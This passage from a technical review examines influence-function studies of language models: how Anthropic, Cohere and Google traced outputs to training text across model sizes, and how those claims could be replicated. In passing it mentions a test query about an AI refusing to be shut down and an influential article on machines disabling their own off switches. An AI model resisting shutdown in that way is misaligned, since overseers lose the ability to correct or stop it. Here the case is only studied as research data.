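$$\langle g_1a_1^\top,\;g_2a_2^\top\rangle=(a_1^\top a_2)\,(g_1^\top g_2).$$

Training on one token therefore affects the prediction at another only if the layer has similar inputs at both tokens and needs a similar change in its output.

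Suppose one entry of a layer's input records the current word and another records whether the passage is satire. The satire entry might be 0.1 in a small model and 1 in a large one. A satirical text that shares no words with the query then adds $0.1\times0.1=0.01$ to $a_1^\top a_2$ in the small model and 1 in the large one. A text that shares a word with the query but isn't satire adds 1 in both. Under these assumptions, the shared word counts 100 times as much as the shared theme in the small model, but only as much as the theme in the large one. Grosse and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

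Their results for separate layers fit it, however. They recomputed the inflation scores on the 52-billion-parameter model for each third of its layers, using only the 10,000 top texts from the original scan. The top text for the middle third was a list of economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit, that never names the Consumer Price Index. The top texts for the lower and upper thirds both name it. Even a simple fact therefore seems to have abstractly related sources, but they rank below the literal ones when the scores include all the layers.

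### How far to trust the examples

The researchers read the lists of top texts and reported what they saw. The paper does not measure how many words these texts share with the query, or how abstract they are, at each of the four model sizes.

Some of the displayed texts are not the highest-ranked ones. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the text about friends ranked second for the clips problem, the Java program ranked third for the binary search, and the text shown for a role-play query about paperclips ranked fourth. Grosse and colleagues say they chose the Java program because it was interesting. The texts they passed over were also relevant, and included a solution to a trigonometry problem, sorting programs and code with if-else statements. So the selection probably made the contrast between the models more vivid without creating it. For the small model, they skipped five texts that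 repeated tokens such as "add", which if anything made its list look more sensible.

The effect of the filter for spurious sequences is harder to assess. The filter drops texts whose influence is concentrated in a few tokens, which could easily include texts that share only one phrase with the query. If it removed more of these texts from the large model's lists than from the small model's, the large model would seem to learn from more abstractly related text than it does.

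Anthropic also asked crowdworkers to read seven of the queries, summarise the top few texts for each model size, and explain how each text related to its query. The crowdworkers had no information about where the texts came from, so they could not have favoured the larger models. They found most of the texts relevant, but they did not rate how abstractly each text related to its query. A text that states the fact in a query word for word is also highly relevant. The paper's main text reports no difference between model sizes in the crowdworkers' judgements.

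The block approximation, which Anthropic used only for the largest model, probably did not cause such a large contrast, because it barely changed the smallest model's scores. Anthropic could have settled this by printing the 22-billion-parameter model's texts next to the others.

### Words the small model did not expect

In all five pairs, the small model's text has the higher score, by a factor of 2.2 for inflation and 27 for the parody. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely. Taken literally, the parody scores mean that one more copy of the post about Nickelback would make the small model 13 times as likely to produce the comic answer about Bieber, while one more copy of the Brexit satire would make the large model only 10% more likely to produce it. The score is a linear approximation,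 which is probably poor for a change as large as the first, but the gap between the scores still needs explaining.

One likely reason is that an assistant larger than any of the four models wrote the answers. An 810-million-parameter model probably assigns very low probability to the assistant's jokes. The query gradient, like the gradient of a training text, weights each token by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it.

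Suppose the small model gives "Nickelback" a probability of 0.02, and the large model, which may have been trained on many jokes about the band, gives it 0.9. The weight on that token is then 0.98 in the small model and 0.1 in the large one. If each model gives the name the same probability in a training text, the weights from the two texts multiply to 0.96 for the small model and 0.01 for the large one. With everything else equal, the training text would score nearly 100 times as high on the small model.

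This could change which kind of text ranks highest, as well as the scores. For the small model, the calculation mostly finds texts that make the rare names more likely. For the large model, other tokens count for more, such as those that set the tone or begin the next joke, and satirical texts make those tokens more likely.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), which introduced the LoGRA method, discusses a related explanation of Anthropic's result. In this explanation, larger models tend to converge faster, until they can reduce their loss further only by learning high-level features, and influence scores favour texts that would still reduce the loss. The paper uses this partly to explain its own results on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, which included many failures. It suggests that data full of frequent but useless patterns, such as random email addresses, leaves a model with many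 low-level features to learn, and that longer training on better data would bring the highest-scoring texts closer to the query.

If this is right, texts that name Nickelback may score low on the 52-billion-parameter model only because it has already learned the name. A small model trained for much longer might then start to resemble a large one, and the pattern would depend on training progress as well as size.

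The inflation query fits this explanation. Even a small model can probably guess "the Consumer Price Index" after "Inflation is often measured using", and this query has the smallest gap in scores and no clear change in the kind of text. But it is only one query, and simple facts may behave differently for other reasons.

### Across languages

Grosse and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with two English queries, the refusal to be shut down and "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". At each of the four model sizes, they took the ten most influential English texts for these queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and computed the same texts' influence on the translations. The English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries for the smallest model, and their influence grew gradually with model size.

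Korean has its own script and shares almost no tokens with English, so token overlap is a poor explanation for the growth. Scores generally fall as models get larger, so that trend can't explain the growth either.

The water query is more informative than the shutdown query. The smallest model's English texts for the shutdown query share little more than stray phrases with it, so there is no reason to expect them to affect a Korean translation. For simple facts, though, even the smallest model's top texts often state the fact. An English sentence about what water is made of could have helped that model complete the Korean sentence, but according to the scores it hardly did.

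The result could still arise because the smallest model knew very little Korean or Turkish. Its uncertainty would then mostly be about which characters follow which, and English text can't reduce that. A larger model that has learned the language is left with uncertainty about the content, which English text can reduce. The result would then reflect how well each model had learned each language as much as how abstractly it represents facts. The test is also small, with two queries and two languages, and the paper shows the results as shading instead of numbers.

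Researchers using public data have found similar influence between languages, though not a dependence on model size. In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on 10,000 examples per task, split equally among five languages. They scored the training examples with TracIn, which sums gradient products over several checkpoints, and examined the 100 most influential examples for each test sentence. In two of the three tasks, the examples in different languages were translations of one another, so every language had an equal chance of appearing among those 100.

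The model drew on training examples in several languages even when the test language was among them, and it did so more as fine-tuning went on. For a Spanish sentence pair about which of two Romanian rivers flows into the other, the third most influential example was a French pair about other rivers. When Choenni and colleagues retrained the model without the most influential examples, its confidence in the correct answers fell. This is better evidence of causation than Anthropic's shaded grid, but it comes from fine-tuning a single classifier. A follow-up, *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (2023), applied the same approach to parts of a network that specialise in one language.

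In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on public web text in English and one of 15 other languages. They measured whether placing a translation in the other language before an English sentence changed the model's preference for grammatical English, and did not use influence scores. The translations helped most when the other language was syntactically close to English, while distant languages tended to interfere. Anthropic chose two difficult languages, Korean and Turkish, which rank thirteenth and fourteenth of the 15 in order of increasing distance from English.

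Issam and colleagues also disabled parts of the network and found that attention units in the later layers drove the transfer between languages, while the MLP layers did not. Anthropic computed influence only through MLP weights, so its test may have missed some of the transfer. The two experiments measure different things, though. Attention matters when the foreign sentence is in the prompt because a model uses its prompt through attention, but it may matter less for what a model learned in training.

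### What open models show about size

Researchers at Google and Cohere have studied the effects of size in models they trained themselves, but nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's comparison on Pythia or OLMo. Several studies of open models provide less direct evidence.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) comes closest to supporting Anthropic's finding with a different method. It counts how often related phrases from a task's questions and answers occur together in the Pile, then measures how closely the Pythia models' output probabilities follow those counts. A close match suggests that the model is reproducing common pairings from its data. Larger models did better on all four tasks, but the match became closer with size only for factual question answering. On translation and reasoning, larger models produced more novel outputs. Anthropic found a similar pattern, including the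 exception for simple facts. However, this study only correlates outputs with phrase counts, so it does not show which texts the models learned from.

A larger model can draw on more abstractly related text and still memorise more passages word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested whether models given the start of a passage from their training data could reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. Across four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the larger ones reproduced more. GPT-2 models of similar sizes, trained on different text, did not show this relationship, so better guessing by larger models does not fully explain the result.

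*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies property induction, which means extending a newly learned property from one kind of thing to related kinds, such as from robins to other birds. It continued the pretraining of Pythia models of several sizes. Larger models memorised the new material faster but were slower to extend it correctly over the first 1,000 steps, which at first seems to contradict Anthropic's claim. The paper concludes that with a fixed amount of data, size increases memorisation at the expense of this kind of generalisation.

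Both findings could be true, because Anthropic measured which texts influence a model at the end of pretraining, while *Latent Taxonomies* measured how a model handles new facts soon after first exposure to them. But the *Latent Taxonomies* finding is a reason not to treat the influence of abstractly related text on larger models as proof that they generalise better in every respect.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured influence without a query and found less dependence on size. It used six Pythia sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with retrained versions of two of them, and scored each text by how far its gradient step moved the model towards its final parameters. Literature moved the models in that direction more strongly early in training, and science and technology texts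 did so more strongly later, with broadly similar changes across sizes. The scores were approximate because they were calculated as if the model had seen every text between two checkpoints at the first one. On the smallest model, their correlation with the exact scores was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late.

Nishida and colleagues could not test Anthropic's claim, because they were not tracing any output to its sources. But their result suggests that which kind of text is useful depends heavily on how far training has gone, which must be true for the explanation based on training progress to hold.

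### Mechanistic Data Attribution

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used EK-FAC to study parts of the Pythia and OLMo 2 networks, mainly induction heads. These are attention units that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely.

The method replaces the query with a test of the head's function, $f_{\text{probe}}$, and uses only the head's own parameters, $\theta_h$:

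$$-\,\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)^\top\,\hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}f_{\text{probe}} .$$

A high score means that the training text helps the head perform its function, although the sign is reversed under some definitions of the probe.

Chen and colleagues checked the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They scored all the text the models trained on while the heads were forming, then took the highest-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, and either duplicated them or stopped the models from learning from them. The heads formed sooner when the texts were duplicated and later when the models couldn't learn from them. Doing the same to randomly chosen texts had little effect. The heads reached similar final strength either way, so these texts affected the speed of learning more than its outcome.

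The top texts for the small Pythia models were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, code, database rows and meaningless repeated strings. For the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report that the top texts showed "robust linguistic and semantic patterns". This seems similar to Anthropic's result, in which surface patterns mattered at small sizes and meaning mattered at larger ones.

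The comparison has several weaknesses as a test of Anthropic's claim. The small models are Pythias and the larger ones are OLMo 2 models, so they differ in training data as well as size. Pythia's training set, the Pile, contains a lot of code and scientific LaTeX, which could put such texts at the top of the Pythia lists. Chen and colleagues also did not retrain the OLMo 2 models, because of the cost. The retraining evidence therefore covers only the repetitive texts, and the claim about semantic patterns depends on reading examples.

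The scores also measure something different from Anthropic's. Anthropic looked for texts that share a theme with an answer. An induction head copies patterns regardless of their subject, so a text that helps it do this may have nothing to do with the subject of any particular output.

One experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the kind of text that helps models form induction heads stays much the same between 14 and 160 million parameters. They used a language model to identify patterns in the high-scoring texts for the smallest Pythia model and to write code that generated more text of the same kind. This synthetic text also sped up the formation of induction heads in the larger Pythia models they tested. The experiment covers only this one ability, and all the models are far smaller than Anthropic's smallest, so larger models could still differ.

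### How to test the claim directly

Pythia suits a direct test because all its sizes were trained on the same data. Anthropic published the full text of its queries, so other researchers can reuse them, but they should add more because the 29 queries are spread over several quite different kinds of task. They should search the same ten million training sequences for every model size. The lists of most influential sequences can then differ only because the models, or the accuracy of their influence scores, differ.

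One pass over ten million sequences for all eight model sizes would take a manageable 70 GPU-days or so, at the efficient rate estimated above of 20 GPU-days for a 7-billion-parameter model. Hundreds of queries could share that pass. The researchers should use the same curvature approximation at every size. Plain K-FAC may be enough, since EK-FAC did only marginally better when Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well such methods retrieve the right training texts. Changing the damping tenfold changed EK-FAC's precision by at most two percentage points.

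Raw scores aren't comparable between model sizes, and a few texts with large gradients can dominate every ranking. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used Kronfluence to study how models learn grammar, divides each score by the size of the training text's gradient. Choenni and colleagues made a similar correction after an uncorrected method put texts in outlier languages such as Korean at the top suspiciously often. Anthropic did not normalise its scores, so a replication should report results with and without normalisation.

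The test needs one measure of shared words and another of shared theme, because an irrelevant text also has few words in common with a query. A simple overlap measure would be

$$O(q,z)=\frac{\sum_{t\in q\cap z}w(t)}{\sum_{t\in q}w(t)},$$

where $w(t)$ is larger for rarer tokens, as in TF-IDF. Suppose a query contains one rare name with weight 9.2 and four common words with weight 0.7 each. A text with only the name scores 0.77, and a text with only the four common words scores 0.23. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) makes a related comparison on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which Ai2 added to the family later. For prompts such as "Renewable energy sources include", it sets the top texts by EK-FAC beside the top texts by BM25. Repeating this across all the Pythia sizes would show whether the two lists drift apart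 as models grow.

Human raters should judge shared theme without knowing which model a text came from. The pool should also include random texts and texts found by keyword search, for comparison. Ratings for the same query are not independent, so each query should count once in the analysis. With 30 queries, overlap would have to fall with model size in at least 21 of them to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

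The researchers also have to control for the probability each model gives the completion. They could let each model write its own answers, although the queries would then differ between model sizes. They could use the log-odds gradient, which removes the factor $1-p$. They could also use Pythia's 154 checkpoints to compare a small model at the end of training with a larger model partway through training, choosing the larger model's checkpoint so that both give the completion the same probability.

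The third approach would separate the two explanations best:

| Comparison | If size matters in itself | If only training progress matters |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small models at the end of training | Less overlap and more shared theme in the large one | The same |
| Large and small models that find the completion equally likely | The difference remains | The difference disappears |
| Early and late checkpoints of one model | Little change | Less overlap and more shared theme later |

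Both effects could of course be present, in which case matching the models would shrink the difference without removing it.

Unlike these comparisons, a training experiment would not depend on influence scores. For each query, researchers could collect one set of texts that shares its words but not its theme, and another that shares its theme but not its words. They would briefly train a separate copy of each model on each set and measure how much more likely the completion became. If Anthropic is right, the shared-theme texts should outperform the shared-word texts by more as model size grows. Li, Le and colleagues' one-step test on Llama 3 shows that this measurement is practical on a model with 8 billion parameters.

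The cross-lingual result would need a separate experiment, because Pythia and OLMo trained mostly on English text and are poor subjects for Korean and Turkish queries. Researchers could train bilingual models of several sizes on the kind of public web text that Issam and colleagues used, with the same amount of each language at every size. They should also include attention weights in the influence calculation.

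A positive result on Pythia would be good evidence for Anthropic's claim, but a negative one would be harder to interpret because Pythia's models may be too small. Grosse and colleagues say that for some of the more sophisticated behaviours, sensible influence patterns appeared only in their largest models, which are larger than any Pythia model.

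## Do facts and reasoning draw on different training text?

Anthropic's first evidence on this question comes from comparing influence across the layers of its 52-billion-parameter model. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to split each influence score by layer, then grouped the layers into nine consecutive blocks. Across the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries, each block contributed a nearly equal share of the influence on average, but the shares for individual queries looked quite different.

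| Kind of query | Where the influence concentrated |
|---|---|
| Famous quotations and simple facts | Upper layers |
| Maths, code and translation | Middle layers |
| Role-play | Middle layers, with some in the lower and upper ones |

The 810-million-parameter model showed roughly the same pattern, but less consistently.

The even average across layers probably comes partly from the formula. If the gradients in one layer were all ten times as large, the product of a query gradient and a training gradient would be 100 times as large. The score would stay the same, because that product is divided by the curvature plus a damping term, which Anthropic set at a tenth of each layer's average curvature, and both would also be 100 times as large. Since a layer can't get a larger share just by having larger gradients, the contrast between kinds of query is more informative than the average.

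Restricting the search to part of the network makes the contrast clearer. One query was an assistant's answer about a superintelligent AI, which includes the words "to survive and thrive". For the upper third of the layers, the most influential text was a passage on business management with the same phrase. For the middle third, it was an article about machines that would disable their own off switches to finish a task. The search of the lower third returned a passage that mentions "superintelligent" fake videos. The inflation query showed the same pattern. However, these searches covered only the 10,000 sequences with the most influence across the whole network, so they would miss a text with a strong influence in the middle layers but little overall.

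The structure of the gradients is a plausible reason, though Grosse and colleagues did not test it. Two tokens' gradients match in a layer only if both the inputs $a$ and the output gradients $g$ are similar. In the lowest layers, $a$ mostly encodes the current word, so the inputs match mainly when both texts have the same word. In the highest layers, $g$ mostly points towards the correct next token, so the output gradients match mainly when both texts continue with the same token. In the middle layers, $a$ and $g$ depend less closely on a particular word.

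Grosse and colleagues say their results fit earlier research that located knowledge in the middle layers. But simple facts have most of their influence in the upper layers, which is hard to reconcile with that research unless the two kinds of research measure different things. For example, a model could store the link between inflation and the Consumer Price Index in its middle layers, while training on one more text about the index mainly makes the words themselves more likely, through the upper layers.

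The choice of layers matters because many earlier studies computed influence only on the final layer, which probably favours literal matches. There is little evidence from open models about which layers to use. In the one-step test that Li, Le and colleagues ran on Llama 3, learning a weight for each group of parameters improved the result only slightly. Equal weights therefore seem to lose little on average, which is consistent with the even spread of influence across layers that Anthropic found, but the test did not separate facts from reasoning.

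### Procedural knowledge

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the training text that models draw on for facts and for reasoning. Most of the team worked at the AI company Cohere, which gave them access to two of its private models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to the pretraining data the models shared. The study tests Anthropic's method on another company's models and data, but it is not entirely independent of Anthropic's study because Juhan Bae worked on both.

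Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do a kind of task, as opposed to knowledge of a particular answer. To find the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19), one subtracts the first $y$ from the second, subtracts the first $x$ from the second, and divides:

$$\frac{19-62}{95-94}=-43.$$

A page that explains this formula helps with every slope question, while a page that states that 19 − 62 = −43 helps with very few. If a model answers by retrieving stored results, pages with the right numbers should influence its answers most. If it has learned the procedure, pages that explain or apply the formula should have the most influence, and the same pages should influence its answers to many different questions.

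Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, half as many as Anthropic searched, by taking six from every batch of pretraining data. Each model then got 100 queries:

| Set | 7 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 40 | 40 |
| Reasoning | 20 two-step sums, 20 slopes | 20 linear equations, 20 slopes |
| Controls | 20 | 20 |

The researchers chose reasoning tasks that the models solved at least 80% of the time. The control queries look like the others but contain their own answers, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The researchers chose factual questions so that the models got half of them wrong.

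The fine-tuned version of each model wrote the answers and supplied the query gradients, while the pretrained version supplied the curvature and the document gradients. This avoids a weakness of Anthropic's study, in which the models might never have written the answers themselves. However, the method assumes that fine-tuning leaves the effects of pretraining text unchanged, whereas in Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula, fine-tuning can remove part of them.

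Long answers tend to get larger influence scores because they contain more tokens to influence. To compare answers of different lengths, Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's information content, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the whole answer. Information content is measured in nats, and an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 contains about 6.9 of them. Per nat, the documents in the sample usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones.

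### Do questions of the same type share their sources?

Every document has a score for each query, so the scores for any two queries can be correlated across the 5 million documents. If the two sets of scores have equal variance, and each is the sum of a part common to both queries and an independent part of its own, the correlation equals the share of the variance that comes from the common part.

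For the 7-billion-parameter model, documents' influence scores had an average correlation of 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions. If a document's influence on a slope question is the sum of a part shared by all slope questions and an independent part specific to that question, the shared part accounts for about a third of the variation.

The researchers then counted the pairs of same-type queries that had a higher correlation than any pair made up of one query of that type and one of a different type. Twenty queries form 190 pairs.

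| Task | Model | Pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step sums | 7 billion | 84 (44%) |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 (63%) |
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 (73%) |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 (18%) |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarity explains most of the correlation for linear equations, so only the other three of the four cases are evidence of procedural knowledge.

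Those three cases are also open to doubt, because the answers share much more than a procedure. In one pair of slope questions with a correlation of 0.89, the two answers match word for word except for the numbers. The query gradient sums over all the tokens in the answer, so two answers with the same sentences should have similar gradients whether or not the model is reasoning. Another pair had the same answer, −22, and almost the same wording but different line breaks, and its correlation was only 0.55. The control queries help only partly, because two of them with nearly identical sentences reached 0.38, but their answers were one short sentence long. A better test would compare solutions that use one procedure in different words with solutions that use different procedures in similar words.

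The content of the top documents is better evidence. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the top 100 of the 5 million documents included at least one that shows how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, for all 20 slope questions, compared with 16 questions for the smaller model. One of these documents was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through two points. The larger model also seemed to draw on a narrower set, with 8 different documents of this kind in its top 100s, compared with 18 for the smaller one.

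A page of practice problems on the order of operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums. A trivia list that gives the height of Mount Everest ranked in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, including one about the largest ocean, which is also on the list.

Ruis and colleagues also argue that code is important for mathematical reasoning. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 documents for reasoning as in its training data, and 62 times as common in the larger model's. But StackExchange and code were also over-represented for the control queries, which need no reasoning, and among the documents that made the reasoning answers less likely. Code clearly affects these answers, but the results don't show that models learn to reason from it.

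### How often does the answer itself appear?

The researchers also searched each question's top 500 documents, the top 0.01% of the sample, for its answer. A larger Cohere model flagged possible matches, which they checked by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

| Questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7 billion | 35 billion |
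|---|---|---|
| Facts | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

(Ruis and colleagues give the smaller model's figure for reasoning as 7.4%, but two out of 40 is 5%.)

The contrast is large, but it is informative only if the sample contains the answers to the reasoning questions. It does for two-step sums, where a search of part of the sample found individual steps for 13 of the 20 questions in documents outside the top 500, so the model had seen those results. However, one such document, containing 5 + 4 = 9, ranked 2,140th out of 5 million, which is still in the top 0.05%. For slopes and linear equations, the search found only three steps outside the top 500. Those answers may rarely appear in the sample, in which case their absence from the top documents is weak evidence against retrieval.

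Ruis and colleagues asked the larger model more obscure questions, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens will often contain no page that answers them. The lower figure for facts in that model therefore doesn't show that larger models depend less on text that contains the answer.

They acknowledge that their results could have the opposite explanation, that the models rely on rare documents the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found are relevant and the arithmetic is very simple. Their argument is reasonable for small sums, which are common in web text and don't need a rare source.

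The two models' scores for individual documents were barely correlated. Across the 36 prompts that both received, the average correlation was 0.02 and the highest was 0.19. Ruis and colleagues link this to Anthropic's finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. A simpler explanation is that scores for single documents don't carry over between training runs. Lee and colleagues found this with MAGIC even when they changed only the random seed. They also found that patterns for kinds of text do carry over, which fits the fact that documents explaining slopes ranked highly for both models.

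Some of the top documents were also plainly irrelevant. For one slope question, the larger model's most influential document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse. The researchers saw such documents more often with the larger model than the smaller one.

### The retraining check

Ruis and colleagues tested whether the scores predict the effects of retraining, using fine-tuning data instead of pretraining data. They fine-tuned a model, scored the fine-tuning examples for their influence on 50 test questions, removed the most influential ones, and fine-tuned the original model again five times. They compared removing examples chosen by EK-FAC with removing examples chosen at random or by TracIn, which with one checkpoint is just the gradient product. The table gives the results for the largest number of examples removed.

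| Model and data | Removed | Random | Gradient product | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7 billion, reading comprehension (accuracy) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7 billion, exam questions (accuracy) | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions. Removing the examples selected with EK-FAC did the most damage in all three cases. On the two accuracy tests, its lead over the gradient product was about the size of the variation between runs.

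These results support using influence scores to study accuracy as well as probability, even though accuracy doesn't change smoothly and the formula covers only quantities that do. But they provide little evidence about the study's main claim, because none of the tests removed pages about slopes or arithmetic from pretraining data.

Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment comes closer to answering the question. Deleting worked examples hurt their small model far more than deleting single arithmetic facts. This supports the view that examples of a procedure matter more than stored results, although the difference may be partly because the worked examples had the same format as the test.

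### Stating a fact and making it more likely

Checking whether a top document contains the answer to a factual question assumes that a model's knowledge of a fact comes mainly from texts that state it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested this assumption on a much larger scale. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, making two passes over the English part of C4, a public collection of web pages with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then searched all of this training text.

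Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage and stores it for reuse. For a text $z$, the stored vector is

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},$$

and the score of a training text for a query is the cosine of the angle between their two vectors:

$$\text{score}(z_m,z_q)=\frac{G(z_m)\cdot G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z_m)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}.$$

$V$ contains the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimiser already tracks during training. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. $P$ is a random matrix that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536. $R$ estimates the curvature in the compressed space. Each side is multiplied by $R^{-1/2}$, so their product contains $R^{-1}$, as in the influence formula. These scores include the attention weights, unlike Anthropic's.

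All the factual queries use a few sentence templates, such as "... is located in the following country:", so texts that merely resemble a template can outrank texts about the fact. TrackStar therefore estimates $R$ from a mixture of training gradients and query gradients. Gradient directions that many queries share have high curvature in this mixture, so applying the inverse of $R$ shrinks them.

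Using the cosine removes the advantage of texts with large gradients. Suppose the query vector is (1, 0), a short relevant text has the vector (1, 0), and a long, mostly irrelevant text has (2, 10). The dot product scores the long text 2 and the short one 1, while the cosine scores them about 0.2 and 1. However, cosine scores are useful only for ranking because, unlike Anthropic's scores, they don't estimate how much the log-probability would change.

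Storing the vectors for all of C4 takes 87 terabytes.

The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located, balanced between common and rare ones. For each query and method, the researchers took the ten top-ranked texts, checked whether at least one stated the fact, and measured how much each text helped the model. To measure this help, they used a "tail-patch" test, in which they gave the finished model one more training step on a single retrieved text and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the ten texts and all the queries.

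They ran the comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and again on all of C4. Existing annotations identify the Wikipedia sentences that state each fact, while for C4 a language model judged whether a passage states the fact. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with gains in percentage points. Gecko is a text-embedding model that ranks passages by similarity of meaning.

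| Method | Wikipedia: fact in top ten | Wikipedia: gain | C4: fact in top ten | C4: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 77.3% | 0.41 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer by more than twice as much. They also helped more than sentences known to state the fact. An investigator who checks influence scores by looking for the answer in the texts is therefore testing something other than influence.

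### Why a text can help without stating the fact

For moderately common facts, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages from C4 stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the two names involved. Some of these passages showed the general form of the answer. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage was about a town named after Robert Gerlaw. Others supported an educated guess. The top passage for the native language of a Dutch writer gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, and the top passage for an Ethiopian man's place of death was about a different man who shares one of his names. A few were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for the query about where Cadillac was founded.

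The model's existing knowledge also matters, since a text has a small gradient if it states a fact that the model already predicts well. The researchers split the Wikipedia results by whether the model already answered correctly:

| Gain in percentage points | Facts the model knew | Facts it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that state the fact | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| TrackStar's texts | 0.69 | 1.42 |

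TrackStar's texts had more than twice the effect for facts the model had learned, but only about 1.3 times for facts it had not. Much of the gap between stating a fact and influencing the model's prediction of it therefore comes from the learned facts.

The tail-patch test also has a bias. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the query's log-probability $f$ is approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla f^\top\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},$$

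which is close to what a gradient method estimates in the first place. Keyword search doesn't use the model at all, so the test favours TrackStar. That advantage isn't automatic, though. A plain product of the optimiser-corrected gradients gained only 0.04 points on C4, because it often returned long, irrelevant texts.

The tail-patch test also measures only the probability of one answer after one prompt. One of TrackStar's top texts repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. A training step on that text might make "English" more likely after any question about a language, and the increase would still count as support for the particular fact.

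### Larger models and texts that state facts

TrackStar ranked texts that state the fact higher as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more tokens. The researchers conclude that more capable models rely more on such texts. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two Cohere models, since every size trained on the same text and received the same queries. The random compression probably lowers the largest model's results most, because they were still improving at 65,536 dimensions while those of the smaller models had nearly levelled off, so the true trend may be stronger.

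This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that larger models learn from more abstractly related text, because a text that states a fact has to get the relation right as well as mention the names. A small model that is influenced by any passage about someone called Alemayehu is matching words, while one that is influenced by a passage about where he died is matching meaning. Anthropic also found that simple facts were an exception, with texts containing the answer ranked among the most influential at every model size. The Google results refine this exception but don't test whether the sources of reasoning become more abstract, because the 8-billion-parameter model was trained only on C4 and answered only 9.7% of simple arithmetic questions correctly.

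Tracing the model's mistakes gave similar results. For 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, at least one of the top ten passages stated the answer the model gave, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais is an actor, but the dataset listed him as a comedian. Most of the other passages matched only part of the query, which suggests the model was guessing from names and associations.

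### What access each study had

All three studies used models whose developers took part in the research. Only Google's training corpus was public.

| Study | Models | Text searched | Material published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Anthropic, 810 million to 52 billion | 10 million private sequences | Queries and selected texts |
| Ruis and colleagues | Cohere, 7 and 35 billion | 5 million private documents | Queries, answers, search keywords, correlations between queries, and selected documents |
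| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* | Google, 154 million to 8 billion | All of English C4 | Prompts, model outputs, and a website for browsing the influential passages |

Cohere has also published a version of its 35-billion-parameter model that was trained further than the one in the study. Outsiders can't recompute the scores from it, because they have neither the pretrained version nor the data. Ruis and colleagues could not release their code, which was part of Cohere's internal software, but on a small model its scores correlated at 0.993 with those from Kronfluence, so the calculation itself is reproducible.

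Google's study is the easier one to repeat because C4 is public, the paper gives the training settings, and a university group could retrain the 154-million-parameter model. The researchers do not list the model weights or the stored gradients among the released material.

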